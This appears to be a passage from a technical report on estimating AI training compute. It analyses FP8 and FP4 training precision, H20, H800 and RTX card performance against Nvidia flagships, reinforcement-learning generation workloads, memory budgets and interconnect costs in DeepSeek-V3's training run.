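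Before making an FP8 copy, the software scales the values to fit the format's narrow range. It finds the largest value in a group and chooses a factor that maps it to 448, the format's maximum. If one factor covers a whole matrix, an outlier can cause small values to be lost. For example, if the largest value is 4,480, the software divides everything by 10. A value of 0.005 then becomes 0.0005, which FP8 stores as zero because its smallest step is about 0.002. DeepSeek therefore scales in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, get one factor for every 128 values belonging to a token, and weights get one for every block of 128 by 128.

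When a Hopper chip adds up FP8 products, it keeps only about 14 significant binary digits, although the datasheet specifies 32-bit accumulation. In a DeepSeek test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore has the tensor cores add only 128 products at a time. The software then moves each partial sum to the chip's general-purpose CUDA cores, which multiply it by the scaling factors and add it to a true 32-bit total. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the tensor cores multiplying, which hides much of the delay. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that the constant movement of data reduces efficiency.

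Outside measurements confirm the limit and extend it to gaming cards. Khattak and Mikaitis, of the University of Leeds, had tensor cores add one large number and several tiny ones, and recorded when the tiny ones vanished from the total. They then built a software model of each chip and checked it against the chip on millions of random inputs. Their paper, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), reports that FP8 sums keep 13 binary digits after the point on the H100, the H200 and two chips from the Ada generation, which also includes the RTX 4090D. This agrees with DeepSeek's figure of 14, which counts the digit before the point. The B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, both from the later Blackwell generation, keep 25 digits after the point. In BF16 all of these chips keep 24 or 25, so the problem does not arise.

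Nvidia's instruction manual documents the reduced precision for Hopper. For the instruction that Ada cards use, it specifies at least single precision, meaning a full 32-bit total, but *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the measurements contradict this. On an RTX 4090D, nominal 32-bit accumulation therefore halves FP8 speed without producing a full 32-bit total.

Some operations stay in BF16 or 32 bits throughout. In DeepSeek-V3 these are the embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers), the output layer, the attention calculation, normalisation, and the gates that choose an expert for each token. DeepSeek also accumulates gradients in 32 bits and keeps the optimiser's running averages in BF16.

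### What FP8 costs in accuracy and gains in speed

DeepSeek tested the method by training two pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained in FP8 and the other in BF16. The smaller models had about 16 billion parameters each and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger ones had about 230 billion each and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. In both pairs, the relative difference in training loss, the measure of prediction error, stayed below 0.25 per cent, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly three times the size of the larger test models, so the evidence for the full model is indirect.

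Whether FP8 training works depends on the details of the method. When DeepSeek scaled activation gradients in blocks of 128 by 128, as it does weights, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, or broke down, after about 300 billion tokens. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 methods, which scaled values in coarser groups, were not stable enough to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need to write its own low-level code as confirmation. It also warns that a new FP8 method may work only for the model designs on which it was tuned. An analyst should therefore not assume that a programme trains at FP8 speed just because its chips support the format.

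The most useful figures for gaming cards come from Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, who trained a model of about 2 billion parameters on RTX 5090s, using DeepSeek's group sizes for weights and activations. This is easier on the RTX 5090, a Blackwell card, than on the H800, which uses the older Hopper design. As *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains, Blackwell tensor cores accept the scaling factors along with the numbers and apply them during the multiplication, whereas on Hopper the software has to apply them separately.

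Models of five sizes were trained in both FP8 and BF16, with 20 tokens per parameter, to compare their quality. FP8 raised the loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039. Based on how loss varied with compute across the five sizes, an FP8 run was calculated to be as good as a BF16 run with 98.0 per cent of the compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, FP8 throughput was 1.36 times that of BF16, or 1.34 times after adjusting for the lower quality. The quality gap could grow in longer runs, such as that of the best Puro-2B model, which trained on about 700 tokens per parameter.

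The gain is well below the factor of two on the datasheet, partly because only 72 per cent of the run's arithmetic was in FP8. The right peak for such a run combines the two rates according to the time each part takes:

effective peak = 1 ÷ (0.72 ÷ 419 + 0.28 ÷ 209.5) ≈ 327 trillion FLOP/s

This is 1.56 times the BF16 peak, so even perfect use of the hardware could not have doubled the speed. At least some of the remaining shortfall comes from the extra time needed to convert numbers to FP8 and from the faster multiplications having to wait for memory more often.

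In its first phase, the Puro-2B run achieved 238 trillion FLOP/s per card, which is 114 per cent of the BF16 peak, 57 per cent of the FP8 peak and 73 per cent of the effective peak. An analyst who treats the 73 per cent as the MFU and multiplies it by the FP8 peak will overestimate the compute by 28 per cent.

The RTX 4090D is a weaker candidate for long FP8 runs than the RTX 5090D. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software that trains in FP8 on ordinary RTX 4090s, but it uses a single scaling factor for each whole matrix. Using several scaling factors within one sum requires either Blackwell hardware or slower software emulation. With coarse scaling and low-precision running totals, a large run on RTX 4090Ds would lack both of the safeguards that DeepSeek considered necessary. The card's BF16 rate is the better basis for an estimate unless the developer has shown otherwise.

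### How FP4 widens the gap to newer flagships

Hopper chips such as the H20 have no FP4 arithmetic. They can store numbers in 4 bits but have to multiply them in FP8 or a longer format, while Blackwell and Rubin chips have faster FP4 units. The table shows the H20's peak rate as a share of each flagship's, with the number of H20s needed to match one flagship in brackets. The last column compares the H20 in FP8 with the flagship in FP4. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* gives the B200's rates as 2,250, 4,500 and about 9,000 trillion operations per second, and IFP's server figures agree with the FP8 and FP4 rates.

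| Flagship | Both in BF16 | Both in FP8 | H20 in FP8, flagship in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15% (6.7) | 15% (6.7) | No FP4 |
| B200 | 6.6% (15) | 6.6% (15) | 3.3% (30) |
| B300 | 6.6% (15) | 6.6% (15) | 2.2% (46) |
| Rubin | 3.7% (27) | 1.7% (59) | 0.8% (118) |

Rubin's advantage more than doubles from BF16 to FP8, so the choice of format affects the comparison with the newest flagship even without FP4. The last column applies only if developers can train large models in FP4. In December 2025, the main evidence IFP cited for this was an early Nvidia experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had used FP4 in training its GPT-OSS model, but only alongside longer formats, so the multiplications had to run on the chips' FP8 units.

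Nvidia has since trained much larger models with FP4 arithmetic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, the second run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia says it knows of no larger stable and accurate training run in NVFP4, its 4-bit format. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result, but it released the model's weights, training data and recipe.

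A 4-bit number in this format can have only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, so the recipe needs more safeguards than FP8 training does. The software scales values in small blocks. Before one of the backward multiplications, it mixes neighbouring values to spread out any outlier. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with the odds set so that the rounding is correct on average. The last 16 of the 108 layers stay in higher precision, along with the embeddings, the attention projections and several other parts.

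Nvidia checked the quality of FP4 training by copying the partly trained Ultra model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switching each copy to BF16 and training it for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the FP4 model's loss was less than 0.4 per cent above that of the BF16 copies. The run diverged at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause. These short branches used less compute than a complete BF16 run would have, but they are a weaker test.

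*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) makes complete comparisons on smaller models trained to 1 trillion tokens. With the best recipe, the final training loss was up to 1.2 per cent higher than with BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and up to 0.81 per cent higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both models kept the last 15 per cent of their layers in BF16. With every layer in FP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A developer's announcement of a short, successful FP4 test is therefore poor evidence that a full run would succeed.

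There is less evidence that FP4 saves much time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speed-up of only about 20 per cent over BF16 for a small model trained in NVFP4 for its first 4.5 trillion tokens and in BF16 after that. Luo and colleagues gained more from FP8, but on a different model and hardware. Larger models should benefit more because large multiplications take up a greater share of their training time.

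Even at perfect efficiency, the parts that remain in BF16 limit the gain from shorter formats. If 72 per cent of the arithmetic uses the shorter format, as in Puro-2B, a B300 has an effective peak of about 5,600 trillion FLOP/s with FP4 and 3,500 trillion with FP8. FP4 is then 1.6 times as fast as FP8, compared with three times on the datasheet. An H20 running the same share in FP8 has an effective peak of 231 trillion FLOP/s, so one B300 using FP4 equals about 24 H20s. If the share is 85 per cent, it equals 30. As of December 2026, a range of 15 to 30 H20s per B300 is more defensible than the 46 in the table. The lower end applies to a flagship programme that still trains in FP8.

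Below-threshold Blackwell cards have FP4 units, so FP4 does not widen the gap for them in the same way. The RTX 5090D's dense FP4 rate of 1,188 trillion operations per second is 8.8 per cent of a B300's, compared with 6.6 to 9.3 per cent in BF16, depending on how far Nvidia slowed the card in that format. It is also four times the H20's FP8 rate. If FP4 training becomes routine, a Chinese programme would have reason to prefer these cards to H20s for arithmetic, despite their smaller memory and slower links.

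## Testing whether memory makes up for slow arithmetic

The H20 does 15 per cent as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads its memory about a fifth faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. If an H100 were limited by memory speed for much of a training run, comparing the chips by peak FLOP/s would undervalue the H20.

### The roofline test

Every operation on a chip involves some arithmetic and some traffic to and from memory. The operation's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved. Since a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, the slower activity sets the pace:

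attainable rate = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of attainable rate against intensity slopes upward and then runs flat. The bend comes where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. In BF16 that is 989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 FLOP per byte for the H100, 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 for the H20 and 147 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 146 for the RTX 4090D. Memory bandwidth limits operations below this intensity, and arithmetic speed limits the rest. The H20 can reach its peak rate at a lower intensity than the other two chips, but that peak is only about 15% of the H100's.

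A typical multiplication in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, might apply a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights to 8,192 tokens. This takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, FLOP. The chip reads the weights and the tokens' values and writes the results, three matrices of equal size that total about 403 megabytes in BF16. The intensity is therefore about 2,730 FLOP per byte, nine times the H100's crossover. An H100 needs at least 1.11 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.12 milliseconds for the memory traffic, while an H20 needs at least 7.4 and 0.10 milliseconds. The H20 still runs at only 15 per cent of the H100's speed, because the memory traffic overlaps with the much longer arithmetic and saving 0.02 milliseconds on it doesn't shorten the total time.

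Some steps in pretraining, such as normalisation and the optimiser's update, have low arithmetic intensity, but they take up little of the time. Even if they took a tenth of an H100's time, the H20's faster memory would raise its training speed only from 15 to about 16 per cent of an H100's.

When generating a single answer, by contrast, the chip applies the same matrix to only one token at a time. It performs 134 million FLOP and reads 134 megabytes of weights, an intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, the H100 reaches 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one per cent of its peak, and the H20 reaches 4.0 trillion.

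### Batches, long answers and prompts

Servers usually generate many answers at once, so they use each weight they fetch for one token in every answer. Intensity then roughly equals the number of answers. The table gives attainable BF16 rates in trillions of FLOP/s for the example matrix, counting only weight traffic during generation.

| Operation | FLOP per byte | H100 | H20 | RTX 4090D | H20 as a share of the H100 |
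|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 8,192 tokens | 2,730 | 989 | 148 | 147 | 15% |
| Generating 1 answer | 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 119% |
| Generating 32 answers | 32 | 107 | 128 | 32 | 119% |
| Generating 128 answers | 128 | 429 | 148 | 129 | 35% |
| Generating 512 answers | 512 | 989 | 148 | 147 | 15% |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 answers generated at once. The number is the same in FP8, because FP8 halves the bytes per weight and doubles both chips' peak arithmetic speed. It can be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives an average of one token in 32, and the H100 pulls ahead in the expert layers only at around 1,400 answers.

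Long answers also favour the H20. To produce each new token, the model reads stored values for all the earlier tokens in the same answer, called the key-value cache. Each answer has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache read per token. For a model with the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers and 8 key-value heads), the cache takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A server with eight H20s can hold the weights and 268 such answers, while one with eight H100s can hold 219. Both servers take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory once, and the intensity is about 27, still below the H20's crossover. The H20 server therefore produces about 22 per cent more tokens per second, which agrees with the advantage of over 20 per cent that Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023.

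The result reverses when answers are 1,000 tokens long. Ten times as many answers fit in memory, so arithmetic becomes the H20's limit, and its server produces only about a fifth as many tokens as the H100 server. The H20 is also poorly suited to reading prompts, because the model processes all of a prompt's tokens together, much as in training. The H20 therefore suits generation only when answers are long and prompts are short, so an analyst needs to know the typical length of both in a given programme.

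### Why training now includes generation

After pretraining a model on existing text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and tool use. In this stage, the model produces much of its own training material. It answers each problem several times, and a program or another model scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model has to generate new answers for the next update.

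A developer can run the two stages on different chips. The generating chips send finished answers to the training chips, which send back new weights after each update. To keep both groups busy, many systems train on answers from a slightly older version of the model. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), of Peking University and the Chinese AI developer StepFun, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model for *StreamRL*. The model's scores rose almost exactly as they did with answers from the current version.

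They also tested splitting the work on a 7-billion-parameter model, running generation on 32 H20s in a cloud data centre and updates on H800s in another cluster. Throughput per unit of hardware cost was 1.23 to 1.31 times that of a set-up using only H800s. The link between the sites carried 80 gigabits per second, yet sending the weights of even a 72-billion-parameter model took under 10 seconds, less than 2 per cent of each round. A programme can therefore use H20s that are in a different building from its faster chips.

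Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found larger gains in *AReaL-Hex* when they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. They compared clusters of roughly equal rental cost, such as 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. The mixed clusters were 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as those with only H800s and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as those with only H20s.

These ratios measure value for money, and an H20 rented for about 35 per cent of the price of an H800. Counting compute requires the speed of each chip. Dividing the rental prices in *AReaL-Hex* by its costs per token gives an H20 about 95 per cent of an H800's speed in generation and 11 per cent in training, both lower than the roofline predicts. The training figure may partly reflect the test's slow network, at 5 GB/s between servers, since many H20s must communicate to replace one H800. The paper also lists its H800s with only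 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, well below the usual 3.35. If that is correct, the H20s should have generated tokens twice as fast as the H800s, so the result is weak evidence that an H20 can beat an H800.

### Where the H20's advantage runs out

The most detailed tests come from Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who built *RollArt*, a system for training agents. An agent acts in many turns, for example by running code and reading the output. They ran the same 8-billion-parameter model on six H20s and on two H800s, since six H20s cost about as much as two H800s.

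On mathematics, which involved few turns and long reasoning, the H20s finished in 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. In a game with up to 100 turns, where the model keeps processing a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time. There were three times as many H20s, so each was worth 42 to 68 per cent of an H800 on mathematics and, at worst, 18 per cent on the game. The mathematics figure somewhat understates the H20, because dividing the same answers among three times as many chips gives each a smaller batch, while every copy of the model still has to read all its weights.

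The best arrangement gave H20s only some of the work. The team reserved 32 H800s for updates and compared three groups of chips for generation, each costing about the same: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and 64 H800s with 24 H20s. The mixed group, which ran mathematics and simple games on the H20s, made each training step 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone. The paper's headline speed-up of 2.05 times comes mostly from better scheduling. The system can also split a single answer, with H800s processing the prompt and H20s generating the reply. On software tasks, this made generation only 3 to 5 per cent faster for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but 11 to 21 per cent faster for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size.

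As reinforcement learning moves from mathematics puzzles to long tasks that use tools, more of the generating stage goes into processing what the tools return. A programme training coding agents may therefore get less from its H20s than the earlier papers imply.

### How much of a training run is generation

Estimates of the share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation range from about half to more than nine-tenths. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49 per cent on a production workload and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning, and their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites earlier results of 70, 85 and over 90 per cent. The higher figures are associated with long answers. *SortedRL* (2026), for example, gives 70 per cent for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues measured 54 per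 cent for an agent learning to fix software, with updates taking 23 per cent and setting up the software environments taking 15 per cent.

In other recent systems, generation's share of the work is near the lower end of the range. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), an update takes about as long as the generation before it. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test on 72 H800s that assigned 40 to generation and 32 to updates. Half is a reasonable starting assumption, but estimates for a model that reasons at great length should also include 70 to 90 per cent.

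Generation takes a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the combined arithmetic. If generation takes half the time, its utilisation is a third of that during the training update. H100-equivalents compare running times, so converting H20s to them should use generation's share of the time.

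Reinforcement learning's share of a run is much less certain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates that the best share of a fixed amount of compute to use for it rises from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one of 680 million. These models are tiny, and frontier developers may choose quite differently. The research group Epoch AI assumes an MFU of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning that used 28 per cent of the arithmetic would take 44 per cent of the chip time. Generation would take about half of that time, or 22 per cent of the run.

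Cursor, a company that makes coding software, went much further with Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a chart from the company attributes 85 per cent of the total compute to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure combines the two, so it is only an upper limit for reinforcement learning. A programme that starts from someone else's pretrained model can use a far larger share of its own chip time for generation than one that starts from scratch.

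### Converting a mixed workload

Suppose a group of H100s takes 100 days to finish a job and spends 50 of those days on generation. Suppose also that an H20 generates as fast as an H100 but does the rest of the work at 15 per cent of the speed. The same number of H20s would need 50 days for generation and 50 ÷ 0.15, or 333, for the rest. The total is 383 days, so the H20s do the whole job at 26 per cent of the H100s' speed. Averaging 100 and 15 per cent would give 57.5 per cent, more than twice the right answer, because it ignores how long the slow part takes.

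In general, if G is generation's share of the time on H100s and g is the H20's generating speed relative to an H100:

value of one H20 = 1 ÷ (G ÷ g + (1 − G) ÷ 0.15)

| Generation's share of the time on H100s | H20's value if it generates as fast as an H100 | H20's value if it generates half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 25% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 26% | 23% |
| 75% | 41% | 32% |
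| 90% | 64% | 41% |

For a run that includes pretraining, 10 to 25 per cent is a plausible range for G, so the H20's memory raises its value from 15 per cent of an H100's to only 16 to 19 per cent. Uncertainty about g hardly affects the result in this range. The rows from 50 per cent upwards apply to the reinforcement learning phase on its own, or to a programme that does little else.

A programme that also owns faster chips can assign each chip to the work it does best. The invented company with 5,000 H800s, 10,000 H200s and 50,000 H20s has 22,500 H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic. In a reinforcement learning phase that is half generation, it could use about 19,600 H20s to generate answers and its remaining chips for updates. The two groups would keep pace with each other, and the company would have the equivalent of about 39,100 H100s. If the H20s generated at half an H100's speed, the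 total would be 34,600.

In pretraining the company still has only 22,500 H100-equivalents. Over a whole run in which generation makes up 10 to 25 per cent, it has about 24,600 to 28,600 at the faster generating speed. These totals optimistically assume that neither the training chips nor the generating chips wait for the other group. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generating chips for every training chip, Gao and colleagues found that the training chips sat idle for up to 62 per cent of a round, waiting for answers.

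### The memory budget of a training run

Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, with 4 for the weight and gradient and 12 for the optimiser's state. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs 512 gigabytes before any activations. Storing the optimiser's running averages in BF16, as DeepSeek did, saves 4 bytes per parameter.

In plain data parallelism, every chip would hold all 512 gigabytes. With sharding, each chip keeps only a slice of some of the data and gets the rest from the other chips when it needs it. The table shows the result for 64 chips.

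| What the chips shard | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 512 GB |
| Optimiser state | 134 GB |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 71 GB |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 8 GB |

The third arrangement leaves 9 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100 and 25 on a 96-gigabyte H20. A 24-gigabyte RTX 4090D can use only the last arrangement, in which the chips have to gather each layer's weights over their links before every use.

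Activations, which the chip keeps for the backward pass, take up the remaining space. A common approximation for a standard model is 34 bytes per token in progress for each layer and each unit of width. With 64 layers and a width of 5,120, a chip working on 4,096 tokens would need about 46 gigabytes for activations.

If the activations do not fit, the software can save only each layer's input, about 2.7 gigabytes here, and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass, increasing the arithmetic by up to a third. In the example, the H20 has room to keep about half of the activations that would otherwise be recalculated, and the H100 about 15 per cent. The H20 then does about 16 per cent extra arithmetic and the H100 about 28 per cent, which raises the H20's value from 15 to about 16.5 per cent of an H100. Using more chips, or splitting each layer across several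 of them, would shrink this advantage by giving the H100 more room for activations.

Reinforcement learning can need more memory than pretraining. The version that Zhong and colleagues tested trains a second model of the same size to judge the first one's progress and keeps a frozen copy of the original for comparison. Each trained model takes 16 bytes per parameter and the frozen copy takes 2, for a total of 34 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Some newer methods compare several answers to the same problem instead of training a second model, which reduces the total to 18 bytes. Chips that only generate answers need to hold just the weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, and the key-value cache. A single H20 can therefore hold the 32-billion-parameter model's 64 gigabytes of weights and about a dozen answers of 10,000 tokens.

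## Measuring what a slower interconnect costs

In every total so far, one H800 has counted as one H100. For language models, the only difference between the two chips that matters much is NVLink bandwidth, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 GB/s on the H800. That makes the H800 the best available test of how much slow links reduce training efficiency.

The H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth affects only traffic inside a server. Between servers, H800s and H100s can use the same InfiniBand, typically at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction. The slowdown therefore depends on how much of a run's traffic crosses NVLink and whether the chips can keep computing during those transfers.

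### Why tensor parallelism suffers most

With tensor parallelism, the chips that share a layer, usually the eight in a server, exchange data before and after each of its two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-MoE*, an account of ByteDance's training software, give the traffic for each part in the forward pass:

numbers sent per chip = 2 × tokens × width × (n − 1) ÷ n

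Here n is the number of chips sharing the layer, and the width is how many numbers represent each token. With eight chips, 8,192 tokens and a width of 8,192, the two parts together come to 235 million numbers, or 470 megabytes in BF16. An H100 sends them in 1.04 milliseconds at 450 GB/s in one direction, while an H800 takes 2.35 milliseconds at 200 GB/s.

A standard layer of this width has about 805 million weights. In the forward pass, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic, or 1.65 trillion FLOP, which takes at least 1.67 milliseconds on either type of chip. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic and about the same traffic. The table adds the two passes and includes the H20 for later comparison.

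| Milliseconds per layer, eight chips | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at BF16 peak | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33.4 |
| Tensor-parallel traffic | 2.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Total if the chips calculate and send in turn | 7.1 | 9.7 | 35.5 |
| Total if all the traffic overlaps with arithmetic | 5.0 | 5.0 | 33.4 |

If communication and arithmetic don't overlap at all, the H800 runs at 73 per cent of the H100's speed. With perfect overlap it loses nothing, but the margin is small. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek found that only about 160 of the 200 GB/s was achievable, which raises the H800's traffic time to 5.9 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic takes. FP8 makes full overlap harder still, because it can halve the arithmetic time but doesn't shorten the messages unless the developer compresses them too.

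Splitting each layer across more chips increases communication relative to arithmetic. The fraction (n − 1) ÷ n barely changes, so each chip sends about as much data as before while doing less arithmetic. Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication. A chip that processes the same 8,192 tokens through four whole layers spends at least 53 milliseconds on the forward pass, then sends 134 megabytes to the next chip. That transfer takes under 3 milliseconds even over InfiniBand.

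ByteDance measured the difference on a server with eight H800s. With the company's other optimisations switched off, Jin and colleagues replaced tensor parallelism in six mixture-of-experts models, splitting attention by position in the text and placing whole experts on separate chips. This raised MFU by 14.9 to 32.9 per cent. Some of that gain is unrelated to the links, since tensor parallelism also cuts each expert into small matrices that the chip multiplies less efficiently.

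### How DeepSeek designed around the links

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism. It divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. To make this fit in memory, it stored some activations in FP8 and recalculated others during the backward pass.

This arrangement moved the heaviest traffic from NVLink to InfiniBand. That traffic now consists of sending tokens to their experts (the dispatch) and back (the combine). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so chips would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for every message.

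DeepSeek responded with a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It splits each batch into small portions, called micro-batches, and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While the tokens of the first are in transit, the chip does arithmetic for the second, and then the two switch roles. DualPipe also calculates weight gradients separately. No other chip is waiting for them, so the schedule uses this work to fill gaps when the chip would otherwise be idle.

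DualPipe feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline, so every chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. The second copy takes little extra memory when the experts are split across 64 chips. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that later work removed both the two-way feed and the second copy.

The traffic can be hidden only if it takes no longer than the arithmetic, so DeepSeek also reduced its volume. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, 32 per server, and sends each token to eight of them. If sending one token to one server over InfiniBand takes time t, sending a separate copy to each expert would take 8t. DeepSeek sends one copy to each server that holds any of the chosen experts, and NVLink forwards it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek also limits each token's experts to at most four servers,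 so the InfiniBand transfer takes at most 4t.

For 4,096 tokens, each with 7,168 numbers, the saving works out as follows at 50 GB/s.

| Traffic between servers, one layer, forward pass | Dispatch | Combine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies, BF16 both ways | 9.4 ms | 9.4 ms | 18.8 ms |
| Four copies, BF16 both ways | 4.7 ms | 4.7 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Four copies, FP8 out and BF16 back | 2.3 ms | 4.7 ms | 7.0 ms |

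Forwarding accounts for more of this reduction than the four-server limit does. If the model chose experts at random, its eight choices would lie on about 5.3 servers on average, so sending one copy per server would already cut the communication time from 8t to 5.3t. The limit then removes about a quarter of the remaining time and, equally useful, prevents cases where the experts are spread over more than four servers.

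The last row reflects DeepSeek's decision to send tokens out in FP8 but return the results in BF16 to protect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also tried a logarithmic 8-bit format, which preserved accuracy better than ordinary FP8 when they simulated using it for the returned results. They abandoned it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication.

In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy of a token to a server, the H800's reduced NVLink can forward 3.2 copies within that server. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about two, because it sends each token to eight experts spread across up to four servers. NVLink therefore had spare capacity even after Nvidia's cut. The bottleneck was InfiniBand, which would also limit an H100 cluster with the same network cards.

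### What the run achieved

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues report 272.8 billion tokens a day, 432 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an MFU of 43.7 per cent. At that pace, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or about 2.67 million GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives nearly the same figure, 2.664 million. Extending the model's context took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

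The 43.7 per cent figure counts every possible pair of tokens in the attention layers, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of those pairs involve no useful work.

| What counts as useful arithmetic | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of tokens in attention | 432 | 43.7% |
| Only the pairs the model uses | 385 | 38.9% |
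| The 6-FLOP rule, which omits attention comparisons | 342 | 34.6% |

The last row is calculated from the daily token count and 37 billion active parameters. Its utilisation figure of 34.6 per cent is the right one for sizing a run with the 6-FLOP rule, because using 43.7 per cent would overstate the tokens these chips can process by 26 per cent. Even the lower figure is near the top of the 15 to 35 per cent range that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining.

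DeepSeek also assigned up to 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that contain the tensor cores, to moving data. Their tensor cores did no useful arithmetic during that work, so communication took up to about 15 per cent of the chip's capacity. The MFU figures already include this loss, so subtracting it again from an estimate based on them would count it twice.

Not all of this loss is due to the H800. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that when Nvidia trained the same model on H100s with DeepSeek's communication software, it also set aside 20 units per chip, and its matrix multiplications became roughly 20 per cent less efficient. Those multiplications take up less than half of the model's running time, so the loss over the whole run is about a tenth, even on the unrestricted H100.

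### Comparing the run with H100s

MFU alone cannot show how much the slower NVLink reduced training throughput. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8 but calculated MFU against the BF16 peak, which makes utilisation look high. Its 432 trillion FLOP/s is 22 per cent of the FP8 peak. If 72 per cent of the arithmetic was in FP8, as in the Puro-2B run on gaming cards, the effective peak would be about 1,550 trillion FLOP/s and DeepSeek's utilisation would be 28 per cent. Whichever peak is used, isolating the effect of the slower NVLink would require an identical run on H100s, which nobody has published.

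The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test by Nvidia, which trained DeepSeek-V3's design on 1,024 H100s, using FP8 with fine-grained scaling as DeepSeek did. It processed 1,412 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's figures work out at 1,542 on the H800, which is 9 per cent faster even though the H800 has less than half the H100's NVLink bandwidth.

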